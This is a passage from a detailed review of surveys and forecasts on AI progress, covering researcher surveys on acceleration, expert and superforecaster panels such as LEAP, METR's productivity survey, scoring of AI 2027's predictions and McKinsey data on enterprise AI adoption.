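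Researchers probably also favour the second half because they recall recent results more easily and tend to understand more of what is going on as they gain experience. ChatGPT probably did little to inflate the 2023 figure, since the 2022 survey closed almost four months before ChatGPT came out and the share rose by only four percentage points between the two surveys. A general bias towards recent events is harder to rule out, because it would be present in every round and could produce a majority like this one in any year. Putting the same question to researchers in a field known to be progressing steadily would show how large that bias is.

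Answers to another question in the survey seem to conflict with the reported speed-up. AI Impacts asked respondents what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered since they joined it. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 to cover the rest at the same average rate. The median projection calculated this way was 19 years. Since this method ignores any acceleration, respondents who had seen progress speed up and expected the speed-up to continue should have given earlier dates when asked directly. But the respondents' combined forecast for machines that outperform humans at everything was later, at 24 years. This may be because machines have to master even the hardest area to outperform humans at everything, while each projection covers only one area. It is also possible that many respondents had noticed a speed-up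 and didn't expect it to last.

### How wording moves the forecasts

Forecasts are less direct evidence of acceleration. If researchers predict earlier dates in one survey than in the last, they presumably think AI is moving faster than they had expected. Articles about the surveys usually lead with these dates, although the dates depend heavily on how AI Impacts asked for them.

The largest effect comes from whether the question asks about tasks or occupations. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when this would be true of every occupation. Both groups were to consider what was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

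| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't, but the questions differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the one about occupations, people estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last. Thinking of such a job is likely to make people give a late date for all jobs.

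The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Respondents given fixed probabilities put the even chance 17 years away, while those given fixed dates put it 34 years away. Respondents may have taken the fixed dates, which were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for the question about tasks, as a hint about what range was sensible. The 2047 date combines answers from both formats, so it doesn't match the forecast of either group.

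It also depends on some statistical choices, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains. Each person gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, so Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the *average probability* reaches 50%, which is not the same as the date a typical person would give. If a fifth of respondents think machines will never reach the milestone, the average can never rise above 80%, and it reaches 50% only when the others put the chance at 62.5% on average. A minority of firm sceptics can therefore make the published date much later, though they would have much less influence under a different method of averaging.

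Some respondents also struggled with the format. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 people because the answers gave machines a lower chance of reaching a milestone by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect human-level machines sooner, whichever way AI Impacts asked. The date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Even the question format that tends to produce later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for the two formats combined in 2022. These changes are more trustworthy than the dates themselves because the wording of each question stayed almost the same.

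The forecasts for narrower abilities are less clear. AI Impacts asked about 32 identical tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. Of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, 15 had later expected dates in 2023. Yet 60% of researchers in 2023 said that their own area had sped up. These results are compatible, because an area can speed up and still fall behind an optimistic forecast, but the forecasts are weak evidence of steady acceleration since 2016.

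### Would AI speed up its own development?

AI Impacts also asked about a possible future acceleration, usually called an *intelligence explosion*. The argument is that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will improve technology faster, including AI itself, and the improved AI will speed up progress further. In the version respondents read, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

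In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct. Respondents also estimated what would happen after machines could outperform humans at every task. The median chance of a dramatic increase in the pace of technology was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in every profession was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

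These medians hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. Only the last was different in 2016, when it was 50%. During those years the field produced the first large language models, and in the final year the forecast date for human-level machines moved 13 years earlier. Perhaps the evidence from this period had little bearing on what would happen after such machines arrived, but "even chance" is also an easy answer for someone who has never thought about the question. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about the timing of human-level AI.

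### Doubts about current methods

Another survey appears to contradict this. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, and 475 people responded. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Scaling here means building larger versions of existing systems with more data and computing power, not deploying a system across a company.

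The AAAI result is compatible with the AI Impacts results because AI Impacts asked how fast an area had been progressing, while AAAI asked whether one particular method would reach human-level AI. A researcher may think that language models improved faster in 2023 than in 2020 and still expect them to stall before they reach human level. The same researcher may also agree with the 2047 forecast, expecting somebody to find a better method in the 2030s, because AI Impacts asked when machines would reach human level and not how.

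AAAI (2025) also reports that 61.8% of respondents believed at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be *symbolic*, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic rather than patterns learned from data. This suggests that these respondents thought scaled systems were missing symbolic techniques, and so would doubt that scaling is enough, however quickly those systems improve.

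There are other reasons to treat the 76% with caution. Two thirds of the 475 respondents worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body, a group that AAAI describes as self-selected. The 76% therefore covers only the people who answered the AGI question, and may not represent all 475 respondents or the field. The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing. AAAI published the report in March 2025, when developers had begun to train models to reason step by step before they answer. One respondent might have seen that as a current approach and another as the new idea the field needed.

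van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, draws attention to a further result: 77% gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. This is a preference, and someone with no interest in building AGI may still think that it is coming quickly.

### Company and university researchers

Interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025 give a better idea than a questionnaire of why people think progress will speed up or stall. The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at companies that build the most advanced models, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the other five were elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

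Seventeen of the 25 participants described a similar path to automated AI research. AI would first become very good at programming and speed up the people who use it. It would then take over parts of research projects while humans set the direction, and finally run whole projects alone. One company researcher thought a model that is really good at coding is already most of the way to doing machine-learning research. Participants disagreed about what would happen after that, and when.

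Company researchers mostly thought that the path was clear and that small improvements would be enough. University researchers more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as an obstacle, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what research is worth doing, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that a model trained to imitate its data will learn to produce the typical idea. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the premise that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

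The interviews suggest reasons for the divide besides access to unreleased models and a stake in the company's success. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies remember what the systems were like two and four years earlier, and remember the arguments that progress would stop, which turned out to be wrong. Participants at companies said that their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, while one student said that people who raised the subject at universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Several people said that those who believe most strongly in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. If so, the divide would exist even if both groups had the same information.

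Industry researchers were underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey. If they are also more likely to report a speed-up, the 60% is somewhat too low, which would partly offset any overrepresentation of enthusiasts. The information gap between industry and university researchers may also grow. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep them, university researchers will be judging the pace of AI from systems that are no longer the best.

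Field and colleagues say they make no claim about consensus, and their interviews are weak evidence of how many researchers accept each argument, though they are good evidence of what the arguments are. They recruited seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People with no interest in self-improving AI were unlikely to be included, so it isn't surprising that 20 of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. One person developed the themes from the transcripts, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants into the categories for some of the counts.

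### How much AI adds to researchers' own work

If AI is going to speed up AI research, the first sign should be that researchers get more done with it. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. But the survey covers academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and all three authors have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A scientist who expects an increase of only 1% could also agree with the statement.

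Between February and April 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked them separately how much faster AI makes their tasks and how much more valuable it makes their work overall.

METR gives an example of how much gains in speed and value can differ. Someone spends 90% of the week on ordinary work that AI doesn't affect, and 10% on a small website that would have taken thirty times as long without AI. The week's output would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks to produce by hand, so the person is 3.9 times as fast. But they would never have built the website without AI, and it may be worth very little. The more people use AI for extra tasks like this, the more their answers to a question about speed will overstate its usefulness.

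The median respondent reported being 3 times as fast, but the median answers to the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2. METR also asked one of the value questions for three dates. Looking back, the median respondent estimated a multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025. The median was 2 for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 for March 2027.

Taken at face value, those figures mean that research is speeding up, because the boost from AI is growing. They don't show a runaway process, since the multiplier rose by 54% in the first year and respondents expected it to rise by only 25% in the second. Twice as much value per worker also doesn't mean that AI as a whole advances twice as fast. If the main limit is computing power for experiments, as many of Field and colleagues' participants thought it might be, researchers who work twice as fast will spend part of the time they save waiting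 for computers. METR calls its measure a proxy for this reason, and adds that it leaves out research that AI systems do on their own.

METR also doubts the size of the answers. In an experiment in early 2025, it measured how long 16 software developers took over their tasks with and without AI, and asked them how much they thought it helped. On average, they overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. As a rough calculation, a multiplier of 2 means that the work takes 50% less time. If the true saving were 40 points smaller, it would be 10%, and the multiplier would be about 1.1. The tools have improved a great deal since early 2025 and people may have become better at judging them, so the error need not be the same now, but nothing in the 2026 survey rules out one of that size.

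Other evidence also suggests that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier experiment and corrected for it, though they may have corrected too much, or AI may help less with the work they do. METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Seven answers out of 349 hardly affect a median, but they suggest that people can be badly wrong about this in good faith.

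The answers were also inconsistent. METR designed two of its questions to have matching answers. For example, someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half of its value in one month without AI. The answers differed noticeably, evidently because people find it hard to imagine a working month without tools they use every day.

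The sample probably inflates the figures further. METR found participants through the programming site GitHub, conference and university directories, the social network X and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, and people who used AI more reported larger gains. METR recommends asking managers, who may judge the value of their staff's work more soberly than the staff do. It also wants to survey the same people again in March 2027, to compare what they report then with the 2.5 they predicted for that date.

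## Have expert forecasts kept up with AI progress?

Expert forecasts have mostly lagged behind AI progress, judging by the few that can be checked so far. Expert panels have repeatedly underestimated AI systems' benchmark scores, and in one case a model reached the score expected for 2030 soon after the survey closed. But one group of forecasters predicted several 2025 benchmark results quite accurately, and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred so far.

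Most expert surveys can't be scored for accuracy, because the answers are too vague to check or the same people are never asked again. The Forecasting Research Institute set up its expert panel, LEAP, in June 2025 to avoid both problems.

### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The researchers looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at the leading AI companies. Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

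Fewer than a quarter of the experts who answered the survey of August and September 2025 were computer scientists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 respondents were 97 researchers from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups' forecasts, and few were statistically significant, so the mix of experts seems to have had little effect on the results.

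The institute sends out a survey, or wave, about once a month. For many questions, each panellist gives a central figure, a low figure that the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has the same chance of exceeding. For example, the median expert's central forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and the median low figure was 9%. Across all such questions in the first three waves, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. In the economists' forecasts of growth, disagreement had accounted for only about a sixth.

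A published figure, such as a benchmark score or AI's share of electricity use, settles most LEAP questions. No statistic can settle whether AI progress has been "rapid", so LEAP will use the panellists' own judgments to settle questions like that when the forecast date arrives. One of these questions caused a dispute.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The original report treated the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

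The difference can be large, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average expectation for the vote is then

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

The institute scores these answers by squared error, which rewards giving the average, so her best answer is 35%. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be the median outcome, 20%. Neither number is her probability of rapid progress. If she had answered 23% as her average, that would imply she thought rapid progress was less than 5% likely.

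Probably few panellists did any of this. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. If most of the others also gave a plain probability, the original sentence describes their views better than the corrected one, but there is no way to find out how many did.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended the design. He said a direct question about the pace of progress could never be scored, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Asking experts to forecast the panel's verdict also reduces the influence of someone who would call any future rapid, he argued. He also said that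 each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report, but wanted the institute to ask for a plain probability as well as a scoreable forecast.

A commenter on the same post objected that panellists had no option below the slow scenario, which already included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. "Slow" therefore covered everything from a complete standstill to progress that some people would find impressive.

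### What the panel expected in 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first wave for the first time. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale. On that scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The table gives the result and others from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

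| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected importance by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Longest software task AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which that length reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

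Expected importance rose modestly. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and the rest moved by more than a point, 15% up and 11% down. Superforecasters changed their answers the most, which halved the gap between them and the experts.

The same wave included a question about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

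The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition that headlines such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" may leave out. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), about halfway between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it is later than the 2047 that AI Impacts calculated in 2023 for machines that beat humans at every task, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work.

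Experts also expect slower progress than the leaders of the companies that build the most advanced systems. Murphy and colleagues note that these leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Company staff seem to be closer to their leaders than to the public. Anthropic reported in *The AI expectations gap* (2026) that 91% of the staff who responded to its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups, polled in August 2026, largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about the future.

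The next two LEAP waves focused mostly on what would follow from slow or rapid progress, so they give little evidence of which is more likely. In June and July 2026, the median expert thought US life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 was rapid and 85 if it was slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Experts expected average life satisfaction worldwide to hardly change in either case.

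In the previous survey wave, which closed on 10 June, the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this didn't count, because the question was about initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models. Even so, anyone who had expected governments to start intervening soon would have seen the order as support for that view.

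### Where progress overtook the forecasts

The clearest miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Some panellists had expected much higher scores, including a quarter of the superforecasters, who predicted at least 60% by 2030.

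A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post makes the experts' error look smaller. The problem set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two solved problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 right about one time in twenty. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it is more plausible when many models try and only the best score counts.

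The forecast for software tasks was closer, but AI nearly reached the forecast level before the survey closed. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its test tasks, then fits a curve that relates an AI system's chance of success to that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the system's 80% *time horizon* as the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. When the LEAP survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

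The panel's two forecasts of task length are also hard to reconcile. The median expert expected task length to slightly more than double, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, in about eight months, but didn't expect a similar increase, from 3.4 to 8 hours, until 2030. The experts may expect a sharp slowdown, or they may have extrapolated the recent trend for the near date and chosen a round number for the distant one.

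METR's tests may not be able to answer the later question. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says AI systems had nearly saturated even an expanded set of tasks, and METR cautions on its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Another milestone is for AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' predictions with those superforecasters made in 2024. Early in 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). That summer, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the two were probably level. Parity falls just short of the milestone, but it came about two years before the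 earliest of the three dates.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes in *Not So Fast* that this means much. It objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human standard comes from a single exercise in 2024. Some superforecasters had made similar points when they gave their early dates. One noted that with enough systems taking the test, one would eventually pass by chance. So a forecaster could correctly predict an early win for AI while thinking the test was a poor measure of skill. The objection to the old standard applies less to live tournaments, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans in the Metaculus Cup as well.

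### What the Riemann proof says about the odds

In the second wave, in August and September 2025, the institute asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The median expert said 60%, while a quarter said more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

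In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof came 14 years before the deadline.

This outcome doesn't show that the experts at 81% were right and those at 30% were wrong. An event with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, and nobody can rerun the years from 2025 to 2040 to count how often AI solves one of the problems. A single success could refute only a forecast of 0%. A common scoring rule, the *Brier score*, takes the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On this question, a forecast of 81% scores 0.04, 60% scores 0.16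 and 30% scores 0.49. The last is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. But if the true chance was 30%, a forecaster who knew that would still score worse than one who was too confident.

The solution's early date is more surprising than the solution itself. If the chance had been the same in every year up to 2040, a 60% total would imply only about a 7% chance of a solution by November 2026, and an 81% total only about 12%. Anyone who expected AI to improve steadily should have given the first year an even lower chance. However, the experts gave only a total probability up to 2040, so their answers don't show whether they expected a solution in 2027 or in 2039.

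Luck matters less when there are many questions. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about sixty should happen. If ninety do, the forecaster was too cautious. Statisticians call the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies *calibration*, and checking it requires a set of questions whose outcomes are known.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on predictions about threats to humanity that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022. Of the 172 questions, 38 have known answers, and four of those concerned AI: scores on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the date when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI progressed faster than expected on all four. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a 25% chance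 and superforecasters 10%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

If each outcome had an even chance of beating its forecast and the outcomes were independent, all four would do so one time in sixteen. But the same advances in language models raised all four scores, so the result is closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. LEAP has the same problem, since a single change in the pace of AI could make dozens of its forecasts wrong in the same direction.

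The forecasts on the other questions help rule out the explanation that forecasters are simply too cautious about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

Across the 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that never happened. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer a panel's median to a single prominent expert's view, even though the median also failed to predict how fast AI would progress. But accuracy on the short-term questions had almost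 no relation to people's views on long-term risks, so a good record up to 2025 is little help in deciding whose forecasts for 2050 to trust.

### Forecasts that were right or too fast

A very different group, readers of the AI progress website AI Digest, did better on benchmarks. They forecast what would happen by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, helped score the results. Most of the 421 participants who said they had experience in AI had no more than five years of it. Half of all participants expected human-level machines by 2030, far earlier than the median LEAP expert. The table compares the participants' median forecasts with the actual results.

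| Test | Best score early in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasts were mostly accurate, except the one for Cybench. That is a little generous to the OSWorld forecast, because the final score was first recorded as 66.3% and later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. Participants overestimated progress only on SWE-bench Verified. Some had reasoned that companies were competing hard on that test, which was true, but scores rose less than they expected.

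The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even from the correct figure, the annual doubling or tripling that many of them assumed would have produced at most $19.2 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

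These forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and half of them expected human-level machines by 2030. Their accuracy does little to support that date, because participants who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about equally well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to conclude from these results that 2030 is on track. Forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores have to do with human-level ability.

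*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, described month by month how AI would automate programming and then reach superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. It scored each result as a percentage of the predicted pace, so a milestone that was expected to take six months but took a year would count as 50%. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

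The individual results vary widely. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The overall figure also depends on the method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating the result. A simple average of all 15 would have been 75%, and the median 84%.

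By August 2026, the estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the rise may be an artefact, because the update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. The update also lists failures that the overall percentage does not show, such as the predictions that China would merge its leading AI projects in mid-2026 and that public attention to AI would grow much more than it did. The group has been open about its misses, but it chose both the predictions and the way to combine them, and others might have chosen differently.

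*AI 2027* and LEAP can be compared directly on their forecasts of task length. A model of progress at the scenario's speed put the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks, or roughly 120 hours, by the end of 2026, whereas the median LEAP expert expected 3.4 hours. The May result of 3.1 hours was far closer to the experts' figure. The horizon would have had to double about every six weeks after May to reach 120 hours by the end of the year.

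Forecasts are harder to judge when they don't include probabilities. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that ends with predictions for the next 12 months, says that 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. A 48% success rate would be excellent for unlikely predictions but poor for very likely ones, and the count doesn't show how likely these were.

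### The odds of a sudden acceleration

All these scores measure how fast AI has progressed. Fewer forecasts address whether automating AI research would speed up progress. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR put that question to eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters.

The study defined acceleration by *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If developers use twice as much computing power, and new algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

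Both groups then answered again on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The groups had apparently disagreed mainly about whether AI would gain that ability soon, and much less about what would follow. Assuming a strong result on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, made little difference to either group's forecasts because many participants already expected one by 2027.

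Experts and superforecasters remained far apart on what acceleration would do to society. In the study, both groups estimated the probability of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. Experts tended to assume that such an acceleration meant AGI had arrived, while superforecasters pointed to physical limits and the likelihood that people would intervene.

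With eight experts, one or two different participants could have changed the median noticeably, and METR calls the results only suggestive. The finding about month-long projects is still useful because it shows what observation would bring the two groups closer together. METR can't make that observation with its current software tasks, because its measurements become unreliable beyond 16 hours and a month of work is about ten times that.

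## Are companies moving AI from pilots to regular use?

More companies have AI in regular use than a year ago, but the share still at the pilot stage hasn't fallen. The most direct evidence is McKinsey's 2026 survey, which ran online from 4 May to 8 June. Its 1,719 respondents ranged from top executives to non-managers, and 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The 89% whose organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function said which phase their organisation had reached.

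| Phase | 2025 | 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenting | 32% | 22% | −10 |
| Piloting | 30% | 34% | +4 |
| Scaling or beyond | 38% | 44% | +6 |

The share of companies piloting AI rose, and the only phase that shrank was the one before piloting. Companies are moving forward, but more seem to be entering the pilot stage than leaving it.

The table also gives a rough upper limit on how many companies moved beyond the pilot phase. If the same organisations had answered in both years and none had slipped back a phase, the six points that scaling gained must have come from piloting or straight from experimenting. At most 6 of the 30 points in piloting would then have moved on, so at least four in five of the companies piloting in 2025 would still have been piloting a year later. But the two samples were mostly different people, and some companies may have given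 up on a deployment and gone back to testing, in which case more of the others could have advanced.

If McKinsey had drawn its respondents at random, each of these changes would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The rise in scaling is well above that. The rise in piloting is only just above it, and the sample wasn't random, so it is safer to say that piloting held steady than that it grew.

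The question also puts each organisation in a single category, although a large one may run its customer service on AI while testing another system in its legal department. Once such a company is classed as scaling, the figures no longer reflect its remaining pilots. The number of pilots could therefore have risen even if the share of organisations classed as piloting had fallen.

Companies have good reasons to keep starting pilots. *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, explains that a small team can usually run a pilot in a few months, with clean data and no connection to the company's other systems. Production usually requires integration with those systems, security reviews, compliance checks, monitoring and maintenance. A project that managers expected to take three months can take 18. Deloitte thinks many companies respond by funding more pilots,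 which are cheap and carry little risk, instead of extending the ones that succeeded, which is harder. But a company that deploys everything that works and keeps looking for new uses will also have pilots every year, so a steady number of pilots isn't necessarily a sign of failure.

### Large companies are ahead on AI agents

In McKinsey's survey, 54% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of those from smaller ones. Companies that large are rare in any economy but make up over a third of the sample, so the figure for a typical company is probably closer to a third than to 44%.

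The gap is widening for AI agents. The table shows the most advanced phase that organisations had reached with agents. Shares are of all respondents, including those whose organisations do not use AI.

| Use of AI agents | Large, 2025 | Large, 2026 | Smaller, 2025 | Smaller, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
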